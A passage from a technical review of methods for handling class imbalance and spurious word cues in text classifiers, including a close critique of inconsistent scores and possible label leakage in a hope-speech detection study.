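| Non-hope comments with the word | 160 | 160 | about 15 |
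| Likelihood ratio of the word | 2.6 | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Chance of hope, given the word | 20% | 73% | 73% |

Both methods scale all the counts in one class by the same factor, so the share of that class containing the word stays the same, and a spurious cue is as strong as before. Undersampling also adds noise, because it typically keeps between 11 and 19 of the non-hope comments with the word, which gives a ratio between 2.1 and 3.6.

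MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, is a real dataset with balanced classes and a strong word cue. Each of its three labels covers a third of the training data. But 76% of the pairs with "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions, according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

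Idrissi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with and without class balancing and measured worst-group accuracy:

| | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Oversampling | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Undersampling | 64.9% | 51.2% |

Undersampling MNLI removes only 309 of 206,175 pairs, so the drop of 2.7 points is probably due to chance or to the choice of training settings. The differences on CivilComments are larger. Its non-toxic class is almost eight times the size of its toxic class, and undersampling discards 87% of the non-toxic comments. The gain from oversampling needn't mean that BERT relied less on identity words, since balancing the classes should help it recognise toxic comments whichever words they contain.

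### Overfitting and fading weights

LaBonte and colleagues got a worse result from oversampling on the same data. They trained BERT until it fitted the training comments almost perfectly. With both oversampling and class weights, worst-group accuracy fell during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They think the network overfits the smallest group in the minority class. In ten passes over an oversampled HopeEDI, the network would process each hope comment about 106 times and each non-hope comment about ten times.

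The two studies are compatible because Idrissi and colleagues used validation data labelled by group to find the best point to stop training. People often don't have those labels.

Undersampling avoids the repetition, but it can hurt when the majority class contains a small, important group. In a set of bird photographs, most land birds appear against land. Undersampling the land birds also removed most of the few pictured against water, and worst-group accuracy fell. LaBonte and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. For example, this could mean cutting the non-hope comments to three times the number of hope comments, then oversampling hope threefold. On CivilComments and the bird photographs, such a combination beat oversampling, undersampling and class weights.

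Class weights can also lose their effect as a neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios up to 256 to 1, the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without them. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and got consistent results.

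The update rule of logistic regression may explain why class weights lose their effect as the model fits the training data. Each update is proportional to the class weight times (y − p), where y is the true label and p is the predicted probability. For a hope comment with p = 0.086, this product is 10.6 × 0.914 = 9.7. Once the model has fitted the comment and p is 0.999, the product is about 0.01. Class weights keep their effect if something stops the model from fitting every example, and Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect.

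### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to find objects in images, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. Ordinary cross-entropy loss on an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

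focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Under cross-entropy, an easy comment with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and a hard comment with p = 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, so the hard comment counts 11 times as much. Focal loss with γ = 2, a common setting, multiplies each loss by (1 − p)², which gives 0.1² × 0.105 = 0.00105 for the easy comment and 0.7² × 1.20 = 0.59 for the hard one. The hard comment then counts 560 times as much.

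Focal loss, though, weights comments by difficulty rather than class. Suppose a HopeEDI comment contains only words that carry no evidence about its class. Predicting the base rate, an 8.6% chance of hope, minimises the average cross-entropy for such comments. The best prediction is about 29% under focal loss with γ = 2, and 50% with class weights. Focal loss makes the model less sure of "non-hope" but doesn't change the label, because its best prediction is always on the same side of 50% as the true chance. If focal loss alone improves recall on a rare class, it must do so by changing how training proceeds, for example by preventing thousands of easy comments from dominating the updates.

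Researchers don't always combine focal loss with class weights. *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), an entry in a text classification competition, used focal loss with γ = 2 and set the balancing weight to 1, giving every class the same weight. It also tried two older remedies, oversampling and random word edits.

### Correcting for the base rate at prediction time

The base rate can also be taken out after training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the usual formula, known as logit adjustment:

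corrected score of a label = original score − ln(base rate of the label in training)

In HopeEDI, this raises the log-odds of hope by 2.36. For a comment with a 20% chance of hope, the log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0.97, which is a probability of 73%. The oversampling table shows the same result, but oversampling requires repeating comments and retraining the model.

The correction works only if word rates within each class stay the same. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this is hard to ensure for small classes, because their few examples may not represent later data. A network's predictions may also reflect a base rate that differs from the training counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this effective base rate from the model's average predictions and corrects for it instead, which raised accuracy on two image collections by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

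Combining this correction with balanced sampling corrects for the imbalance twice. In HopeEDI, the predicted probability of hope for a comment with no evidence for either class would rise from 50% to 91%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the combination on images with an imbalance ratio of 100. Accuracy was 47.2% with the correction alone and 45.0% with both. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 5 points but lowered it on the most common ones by 14.

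Even a correct adjustment reduces missed hope comments only by adding false alarms, so whether it helps depends on how much each error matters. Henning and colleagues conclude in their survey that resampling and new loss functions bring small to moderate gains, though results are hard to compare without a shared benchmark.

### Synthetic texts with borrowed words

A program can generate new minority texts instead of repeating existing ones. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, picks a minority example and one of its nearest minority neighbours and creates a point between them. When texts are represented as word counts, a synthetic text therefore contains only words that appear in the real minority texts.

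A larger sample of real text brings new words. In *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification*, Avela and Ilmonen (2025) doubled the number of trade headlines they took from a collection of Reuters news, and 211 new words appeared. Of these, 156 were already in a half-sized sample of the other headlines, so before the doubling they had wrongly seemed exclusive to the majority class.

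Their method generates a text one word at a time and picks each word according to how often it follows the previous one:

weight of the next word = count in minority texts + γ × count in majority texts

(This γ is unrelated to the one in focal loss.) The program uses the majority count only when the previous word also occurs in minority texts, so it reaches the majority's vocabulary through words that both classes share. Suppose "love" comes before "you" three times in hope comments and before "pizza" ten times in non-hope comments, with no other continuations. With γ = 0.1, the weights are 3 and 1, so "pizza" follows "love" 25% of the time. With γ = 1, the weights are 3 and 10, and the share rises to 77%. After a word found only in majority texts, the program draws the next word from the minority's overall word distribution.

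Unlike plain oversampling, this does change likelihood ratios. "Pizza" now occurs in some hope texts, so it is weaker evidence for "non-hope". The effect resembles smoothing, except that words that often follow shared words get more of the extra counts.

Avela and Ilmonen tested a support vector machine on many categories. These are the averages for Reuters categories with less than 1.5% of the articles, which they oversampled to 20% of the training data:

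| Oversampling method | Headlines: balanced accuracy | Headlines: F1 | Full articles: balanced accuracy | Full articles: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Repeated texts | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Generated, γ = 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Generated, γ = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Generated, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Borrowing words gives the best balanced accuracy but lowers F1, and on headlines F1 is worse than with no oversampling. The classifier finds more of the rare articles but also raises many more false alarms. If a category contains 1% of the articles, wrongly flagging 1% of the others produces about as many false alarms as there are articles in the category.

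Avela and Ilmonen suggest that users choose γ according to which error matters more. But lowering the classifier's cut-off also trades precision for recall, and their comparison doesn't include this, so it is unclear how much of the gain in balanced accuracy comes from the borrowed words.

### Balanced overall, skewed within a language

Labels can be balanced across a dataset but imbalanced within parts of it. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, built a training set of French and English sentence pairs in which each language made up half the data and each label a third. But half of the French pairs were entailments and a sixth were contradictions, while in English these shares were reversed.

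In this set, 75% of entailments are French but only 25% of contradictions are. A French word such as "le", which is equally common in French pairs whatever their label, is therefore three times as common in entailments as in contradictions. Almost every word in each language becomes a cue in the same way.

Multilingual BERT learned to associate each language with the label overrepresented in it. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 78.3%, compared with 81.0% after training on data with the same label shares in both languages. It labelled 41% of the English test pairs as contradictions and only 23% as entailments. Jung and van der Plas also estimated each token's contribution to the prediction with SHAP values, which compare predictions with different tokens hidden. Tokens that contributed almost nothing in the balanced model pushed this model's predictions toward the label overrepresented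 in their language.

Ordinary class weights can't help here, because the totals are already equal. Jung and van der Plas calculated weights for each language separately:

weight = examples in the language / (number of labels × examples in the language with that label)

A French contradiction gets a weight of 1 / (3 × 1/6) = 2, and a French entailment gets 0.67. Weighting the examples this way raised accuracy to 79.5%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. On shopping reviews in six languages, it recovered about half.

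### Should any single word predict the label?

Language is one cue with two values in that experiment, so balancing it is simple. A vocabulary has thousands of words, and before balancing them it helps to know which ones ought to be balanced. Gardner and colleagues would balance all of them. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single word:

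P(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

They argue that people understand language by combining words, each of which means little on its own. "Amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't label a review from that word alone. They accept that a developer who just wants to sort film reviews accurately has good reason to use "amazing", but they are concerned with data for building and testing systems that understand how people express an opinion.

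They also examined getting closer to this goal by keeping only the training examples that were ambiguous for an earlier model. In SNLI, far fewer words had significant z-scores in that subset than in a random subset of the same size. But they find filtering somewhat unsatisfying because it deletes whole examples over one word. If a word nearly always appears with the same label, filtering could remove it from the data almost entirely.

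Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds by distinguishing two properties. A word is *uninformative* if the labels are distributed the same way with and without it. The label is *invariant* to a word if replacing that word wouldn't change the label. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein would target "pizza", because it is informative although the label is invariant to it. Reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" negatively.

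Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show how strict the competency view is. Suppose 95% of positive reviews say that the food "was delicious" and 5% that it "wasn't disappointing", while 80% of negative reviews say "was disappointing" and 20% "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then occurs in 95% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. To make it uninformative without changing the positive reviews, 95% of negative reviews would have to say "wasn't delicious". But then "wasn't" would occur in 95% of negative reviews and only 5% of positive ones, making it a very strong cue. Both words are uninformative only if exactly half of the reviews in each class use the negated phrase, which isn't how people write.

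Eisenstein seems right about ordinary classifiers. A hope speech detector should react to words of encouragement, and removing their association with hope would discard much of the information it needs. The competency view makes more sense for SNLI, because a word such as "cat" has no bearing on whether one sentence implies another. A difficulty with Eisenstein's approach is that somebody who knows the task has to decide which replacements should leave the label unchanged.

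### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that every single-word cue is spurious and ask where that leads. They use a training set of four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. But a model can get every text right by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" on its own. If single words are spurious because context can override them, then pairs are spurious too, and sarcasm can override much longer phrases.

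Balancing the pairs as well would require adding each text again with the opposite label, such as "very good" with a negative label. Every text would then occur once with each label, leaving nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing removes the spurious cues and keeps enough meaning.

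They also think a model should have sensible defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who is told nothing else should assume so. Balancing the data to remove this default would discard useful knowledge just because it has exceptions. They don't extend this argument to social stereotypes, where a default can do harm.

Their argument shows that balancing can't remove every cue, but not that balancing single words is harmful or useless. Nobody in this dispute proposes balancing all combinations, and Schwartz and Stanovsky say that partial balancing can improve generalisation. Experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

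### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith ran the most direct experiment in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023). They used SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions ask the same thing). In all three tasks, a single word should be almost no help in predicting the label.

The measure of a model's bias uses the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the training data, excluding very common words. "Nobody" is an extreme case, appearing in 2,368 contradictions in the SNLI training data and only 13 examples with other labels. For each word, the *usual-label set* contains the test examples that have the word and its usual label, and the *unusual-label set* contains those that have the word and another label. The sets are then pooled over all the words. An example that has several of the words can be in both pooled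 sets.

If a model relies on these words, it should be more accurate on the usual-label set. A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain the difference. It calculates how often randomly shuffling the correct and incorrect answers among the examples would put at least as many correct answers in the usual-label set as the model actually got there.

Suppose there are six usual-label examples and four unusual-label ones, and the model gets only the six usual ones right. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten answers are correct, and only one gives this result, so the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005.

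The test assumes that the model guesses each label about equally often, which is roughly true for these datasets but would not be for HopeEDI. It also doesn't separate reliance on a word from other reasons why unusual examples are harder. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite" in SNLI. Examples containing this word are usually labelled neutral because the photographs behind the sentences can't show anyone's favourite thing, and those with another label may simply be of poor quality.

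They then multiplied each training example's loss by a weight. An optimisation program chose the weights so that, for every word with at least 100 occurrences, the total weight of each label was as close to equal as possible. This covered 3,866 words in SNLI, 3,770 in QNLI and 4,386 in QQP. They also tried MNLI, but the weights made its word balance worse, so they left it out of the training experiments.

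The table gives the average gap between a word's label shares and the target, in percentage points, and the same gap for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words:

| | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The weights reduced the gap for single words by about 70% in QNLI and QQP but only 30% in SNLI, and they made word pairs more skewed in all three datasets.

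### What the retrained models did

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each version of the data. They also trained LSTMs from scratch, so that pretraining couldn't be the source of any bias. These are the p-values from the permutation test:

| | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
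| QQP, RoBERTa | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SNLI, LSTM | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI, LSTM | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP, LSTM | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

After reweighting, the evidence of bias in RoBERTa weakened on SNLI and QQP but remained very strong. Validation accuracy changed by only about a point. The LSTMs were all still biased, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The paper describes a general rise in the LSTMs' p-values, but the p-value for QQP fell.

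Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias, but their results support this more strongly for some datasets than for others. RoBERTa showed no significant bias on QNLI after reweighting, though it had little to begin with. In SNLI, the words were still fairly unbalanced after reweighting, so some remaining bias is unsurprising. QQP provides stronger evidence, because the bias remained even though reweighting removed most of the imbalance.

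Like z-scores, the p-values are a poor measure of how large the bias is, so a rise from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ could reflect a large or a modest improvement. The accuracies on the usual and unusual sets would be more informative.

### Why the bias survived

Serrano and colleagues suggest that word pairs carried the old bias into the models, much as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy example. This is plausible, but the growth in skewed pairs is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Their measure ignores which label a pair favors, so it would also rise if pairs became skewed toward *unusual* labels. That could easily happen when a few examples get very large weights, because every pair in those examples then becomes skewed toward the example's label.

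They also suggest that the unusual examples lack variety. Balancing "nobody" perfectly would require giving each of the 13 unusual examples, on average, 364 times the weight of each contradiction. The model would still have only 13 such examples to learn from, so it could memorise them as exceptions and still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction elsewhere.

The fading effect of weights that Byrd and Lipton described may also have contributed, since RoBERTa trained for 15 passes over the data. If so, the experiment is partly a test of weighting itself. Collecting several thousand new sentences in which "nobody" doesn't signal a contradiction would balance the word without extreme weights and might work better.

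The models in this study date from 2019 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication. The closest later work is about social stereotypes. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned language models on data with reduced bias and found that this didn't reliably make the models less biased. Some smaller models overcorrected and became more likely to complete male-stereotypical sentences with female terms. One explanation it offers is that fine-tuning datasets are too small to override what a model learned from far more text in pretraining. That can't explain the bias in Serrano and colleagues' LSTMs, which weren't pretrained.

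## Does deleting the shared words help?

The evidence so far suggests that deleting the shared words probably doesn't help. Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues reported that deleting them from hope speech comments raised macro F1 from 0.67 to 0.95. But the 0.67 is inconsistent with their test set, and their filter may have used the labels of the test comments. Removing a smaller, carefully chosen set of words can help on texts where those words mislead the classifier, though it lowers accuracy on other texts.

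### The hope speech experiment

Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages, on the English comments in HopeEDI. LIME gave "this" the highest score of the four words in "This world needs love", which the researchers took as confirmation that word overlap was harming the model. But the four scores range only from 0.05 to 0.08, and LIME's scores vary between runs. The researchers then tried three remedies.

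One remedy was focal loss, which reduces the weight of comments the model already classifies confidently. Another was to generate extra hope comments, either by having BERT fill in a few masked words or by translating comments into French or Spanish and back. The masking method turned a girl's "Im only 11" into "I'm only 11 months". The last remedy was to delete words that occur in both classes, which shortened the comments by about five words on average.

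The reported macro F1 on the test set was 0.67 for the baseline, 0.79 with focal loss, 0.77 with French back-translation and 0.95 with deletion.

### A baseline that doesn't fit the test set

For the baseline, the paper gives F1 scores of 0.636 on hope and 0.701 on non-hope, and a weighted F1 of 0.929. A weighted average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so at least one of these scores is wrong.

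The two class scores can't come from the English test set, which has 250 hope and 2,593 non-hope comments. At the reported recall of 0.61 on hope and 0.73 on non-hope, the model would correctly label 152 hope comments and mislabel 706 non-hope comments as hope. Its precision on hope would then be 0.18, but the paper reports 0.67. The class scores are consistent with each other only if the test set had about 1.12 non-hope comments for each hope comment, instead of 10.4, so they may come from other data.

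The weighted scores do fit the English test set. Weighted precision is 0.9277, weighted recall is 0.9307 and weighted F1 is 0.9290. These three scores are only possible together if the model finds 139 of the 250 hope comments and mislabels 86 other comments as hope, which gives a macro F1 of 0.77.

Someone who trusts the reported hope score more can combine it with the weighted F1:

F1 on non-hope = (0.929 − 0.088 × 0.636) / 0.912 = 0.957

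macro F1 = (0.636 + 0.957) / 2 = 0.80

The same calculation gives 0.79 on the validation set, so the true baseline was probably between 0.77 and 0.80. Within that range, 0.77 seems more likely because it doesn't depend on the faulty class scores.

The deletion results look impossible in the same way, because the weighted F1 of 0.984 is higher than both class scores, 0.962 and 0.937. The cause here seems to be that the table's rows and columns are swapped. The three numbers printed as precision, recall and F1 for hope are the precision for hope, for non-hope and on average. Swapping them back makes all the numbers consistent. F1 is then 0.907 on hope and 0.991 on non-hope, and macro F1 is still 0.949.

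The next table gives the number of hope comments found and the number of false alarms, worked out from the reported scores:

| Training method | Hope comments found (of 250) | False alarms | F1 on hope | Macro F1, reported | Macro F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 139 | 86 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Focal loss (γ = 2) | 141 | 92 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Masked-word augmentation | 135 | 79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
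| French back-translation | 138 | 85 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| French back-translation and focal loss | 137 | 69 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | 220 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deletion and focal loss | 220 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With focal loss, the classifier finds two more hope comments than the baseline but adds six false alarms, which is no improvement. The reported macro F1 for focal loss is 0.786, but the mean of its two class scores is 0.772. Augmentation has no measurable effect either. With only 250 hope comments, the number found varies by about eight by chance alone. The paper also reports identical test scores for three augmentation runs, so at least some of those scores are probably copying errors.

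Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues noticed that focal loss and augmentation seemed to improve only the non-hope class and slightly harm the hope class. They attributed this to a fixed γ and to new words that belong with non-hope, but the pattern probably needs no special explanation. Their baseline F1 on non-hope was 0.70, far below the 0.95 that a classifier gets by always answering "non-hope", so any normal result would look like a large gain on that class.

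Only deletion still has a large effect. Its gain is given as 0.28 in the abstract but 0.17 in the conclusion, and the lower figure is roughly its lead over the next-best method. Against a corrected baseline, the gain is 0.15 to 0.18. With deletion, the model misses 30 hope comments instead of 111 and raises 15 false alarms instead of 86, which would be a remarkable improvement if it were real.

### Which words did they delete?

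The description of the procedure contradicts itself. The procedure compares the distinct words of the two classes, calculates an overlap score for each pair of words, and applies a threshold τ to the scores. According to the text, it removes words that score at or above τ. The pseudocode instead sets scores below τ to zero and then removes the words that score zero. The formula doesn't resolve the contradiction, because a list of distinct words contains each word only once, so no single match can reach a threshold of 25 or 50. The procedure was probably meant to count how often each shared word occurs.

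The paper also gives two values for τ. It introduces the main results with τ = 50, then says that τ was fixed at 25.

Three example comments help to show what happened:

| Original comment | After deletion |
|---|---|
| "God gave us a choice and my choice is to love" PROTECT THIS CHILD | "God love" PROTECT THIS CHILD |
| I love how kids can react so positively to this | kids react positively |
| Good thing my country never had slavery | Good thing country slavery |

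Most of the deleted words are very common, such as "a", "is" and "to", so the procedure seems to have removed frequent shared words, as the text describes. In that case, a higher threshold τ should delete fewer words. But the paper reports that a higher τ leaves the model with too little context, which suggests that it deletes more words, as in the pseudocode.

The examples also suggest that the program split comments at spaces and treated capital and lowercase letters as different. It deleted "love" from the second comment but kept it in the first, where a quotation mark follows it. It also deleted "this" but kept "THIS", so the word that prompted the deletions stays in the data whenever someone writes it in capitals.

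### How the labels could leak into the test comments

A filter that treats every comment the same way can't add information. A classifier could make any prediction from the full comment that it can make from "kids react positively", by ignoring the other words. Deletion might make training easier and so bring a modest gain, but it seems unlikely to eliminate nearly three quarters of the missed hope comments.

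A filter that uses the labels, however, can leak them into the text. The procedure takes two sets of comments as input, one for each class. That is fine for training comments, whose labels are known. A test comment has to be filtered without its label, and Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues don't explain how they did this.

Suppose that in the training data "sunrise" occurs only in hope comments, "plumber" occurs only in non-hope comments, and every other word occurs in both. A test comment reads "This sunrise cheered up my plumber". A fair filter deletes the words that both classes share in training and leaves "sunrise plumber", whatever the comment's label.

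Now suppose the filter is run on all the data at once, with the test comments sorted by label. If the comment is labeled "hope", "plumber" occurs in a hope comment, so the filter deletes it as a shared word and leaves only "sunrise". If the comment is labeled "non-hope", the filter deletes "sunrise" and leaves "plumber". The classifier learned from the training data that "sunrise" means hope and "plumber" means non-hope, so it predicts the label correctly either way, even if the label was assigned at random.

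Filtering each class against the other class's training vocabulary also leaks the label. A test comment labelled "hope" loses every word that occurs in non-hope training comments, including "plumber", and one labelled "non-hope" loses "sunrise". Using a threshold to keep rare words weakens the leak in both cases but may not remove it.

There is no proof that this happened, but there are two reasons to suspect it. The paper reports that the classes share 1,288 words *within the validation set*, a count that requires the validation labels. The score is also suspiciously high given how much the annotators disagreed. With an agreement of 0.63 and 8.6% of comments labelled hope, scoring one annotator's labels against another's would give an F1 on hope of about 0.66. The final labels are majority votes, so they are more reliable than one person's, but an F1 of 0.91 is still surprising for a model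 that reads comments with words missing. The code is on GitHub, so someone could check how it handles the test set.

### Deletion leaves perfect cues

Even with a fair filter, deleting shared words is an odd way to make a model rely less on words. Deleting all 5,084 shared words from HopeEDI would leave only words found in one class, 2,208 for hope and 28,374 for non-hope. Each would be a perfect cue in the training data, so a program using only those two word lists could correctly label every training comment that still has a word in it.

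These cues are perfect mainly because they are rare. A word unrelated to the label that occurs once in the training data will appear in only one class. If it appears in a hope comment, a classifier that relies on it will be wrong about nine times in ten, because most new comments containing the word will be non-hope.

Deletion removes the words with the most reliable evidence. A shared word that occurs in 40 hope comments and 160 non-hope ones provides enough examples to estimate its likelihood ratio reliably, but deletion removes it and keeps a word that occurred once. "Love", which was deleted from the comment about kids, is plausibly a genuine cue for hope, yet it would appear in both classes in almost any large collection of comments.

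Complete deletion would also leave very little text, because only the 2,208 exclusive words would remain to cover 1,962 hope comments. If most of those words occur only once, the comments would keep little more than one word each on average, and about a third would probably keep none. A classifier can only label an empty comment by the base rate, as non-hope. The comments in the experiment lost about five of their roughly 18 words on average, so the deletion must have been partial. Partial deletion produces less extreme data, but it still shifts the balance from well-measured words to rare ones.

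### Losing the meaning of a comment

The annotators labelled "Good thing my country never had slavery" as hope. Deleting the shared words leaves "Good thing country slavery", which could just as well be praise of slavery. The model trained with ordinary loss still classified it as "hope", while the one trained with focal loss classified it as "non-hope". Neither label is clearly right for the shortened text.

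"Never" may well occur at about the same rate in both classes, which would make it useless as evidence on its own, but it reverses the meaning of the words after it. Deleting it also changes how BERT represents "slavery". In addition, BERT was pretrained on ordinary sentences, and "God love" is not much like them.

Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues say that about 5% of the comments were misclassified, including some left without enough context, but the counts in the table give an error rate of 1.6%. They leave the effect of deletion on context for future work.

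### The journal version and later scores

Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2024 under the same title, but the abstract in the journal's record describes a different study. That abstract covers recurrent neural networks for English, Tamil and Malayalam and doesn't mention deleting words. It is identical to the abstract of *KU_NLP@LT-EDI-EACL2021*, a workshop paper by another team (M K and A P, 2021). The record's keywords still include focal loss and data imbalance, so the article itself is probably their hope speech study with the wrong abstract attached.

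The mistake has confused other researchers. *Detecting Hope Across Languages* (Abiola, Abiodun and colleagues, 2025) appears to summarise the study from this abstract. It credits the study with recurrent networks and with F1 scores of 0.93, 0.58 and 0.84, which are the 2021 team's weighted scores for the three languages.

Later experiments on the English data support the corrected baseline. *Beyond Negativity* (Yadav, Khan and colleagues, 2023) used the same training and test split and reported a macro F1 of 0.755 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.760 for HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on abusive comments. These scores are close to 0.77 and far from 0.67 and 0.95.

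Yadav and colleagues also created extra hope comments by randomly inserting, swapping and deleting words until the two classes were almost the same size. With this added data, BERT's score fell to 0.705 and HateBERT's to 0.687. Yadav and colleagues conclude that augmentation helped, but their only support seems to be a third model, which scored 0.760 with the augmented data. They don't report that model's score without augmentation. Hasija, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding the Signal* that replacing words with synonyms notably improved recall and F1 on the same data. The evidence on augmentation is mixed, and some of the disagreement may come from the small number of hope comments in the test set.

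### Would it be enough to delete stop words?

Stop words are common words with little content, such as "and", "of" and "the". They make up most of the words deleted from the example comments. Whether deleting only stop words is safe depends on how well they predict the label, which Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) measured in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*. They kept only the stop words in each text, shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The classes were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

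| Dataset | Accuracy with full texts | Accuracy with shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Stanford film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% |

Stop words are evidently cues, even though both classes share them in any reasonably large collection. A simple rule that multiplies their likelihood ratios, much as naive Bayes does, also beat guessing on all six datasets. On BoolQ, BERT did nearly as well with only the stop words as with the full text.

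A model may not use these cues when it has the full text, though. To find out, Liusie and colleagues trained models on complete IMDB reviews and tested them on tweets, where stop words don't have the same link to the label. BERT's accuracy was 71.2%, and its predictions followed the stop-word pattern of the IMDB reviews only slightly. A network of the same design without pretraining got 59.1%, and its predictions clearly followed the pattern. A pretrained model therefore has less to gain from deleting stop words than one trained from scratch, and hope speech researchers mostly use pretrained models.

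Deleting stop words can also change what a text means. The widely used NLTK list, which Liusie and colleagues took their stop words from, includes "no" and "not", so deleting everything on it turns "not good" into "good". Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues cite one earlier study that found removing stop words made no difference to performance, and another that found a ready-made list made sentiment classifiers worse.

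### Removing only the words judged spurious

Wang and Culotta tried to remove only the spurious words, such as "Spielberg", and keep genuine ones, such as "masterpiece". They started with the words that had the largest weights in a logistic regression, regardless of whether those words occurred in both classes.

Judging every word by hand would be slow, so a second classifier does it. For each sentence with a given word, a program takes up to five words on either side and finds the most similar context around a different word. If the paired sentences usually have opposite labels, the word is probably genuine. The second classifier combines this with other measures, such as how close the matches are, and needs only 200 to 300 words labelled by people. Given one spurious and one genuine word, it ranks them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. It makes some clear mistakes,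 such as classing "parasites" as spurious in toxic comments.

They then removed words from the sentiment classifier one after another, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured the effect separately on sentences where the cues mislead (a negative review that mentions Spielberg) and on sentences where the cues help:

| Test sentences | Effect of removing spurious words |
|---|---|
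| Cues mislead, film reviews | Up to 20 points better |
| Cues mislead, Kindle book reviews | Up to 30 points better |
| Cues help, both datasets | About 20 points worse |
| All of these sentences together | Gradually worse |

The scores are areas under the ROC curve, scaled from 0 to 100. Removing the cues lowers the overall score because the test data contain more sentences where the cues help than sentences where they mislead. Removal is still worthwhile if the cues may stop working, or if errors on the misleading sentences are especially harmful. In toxicity detection, removing the cues raised accuracy on the misleading sentences by up to 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets.

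As a control, Wang and Culotta also removed words from the same list in random order. If removing any heavily weighted word helped as much, the judgements about meaning would add nothing. On the film reviews, removing words in the order based on those judgements helped much more than removing them at random.

This is the best evidence that deleting words can make a classifier more robust, but it comes from datasets with classes of equal size, and the texts were single sentences or tweets. The sentiment model was a bag of words, in which removing one word doesn't change how the others are represented. The results may not carry over to BERT, which can often infer a missing word from its context.

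### Rewriting the text instead

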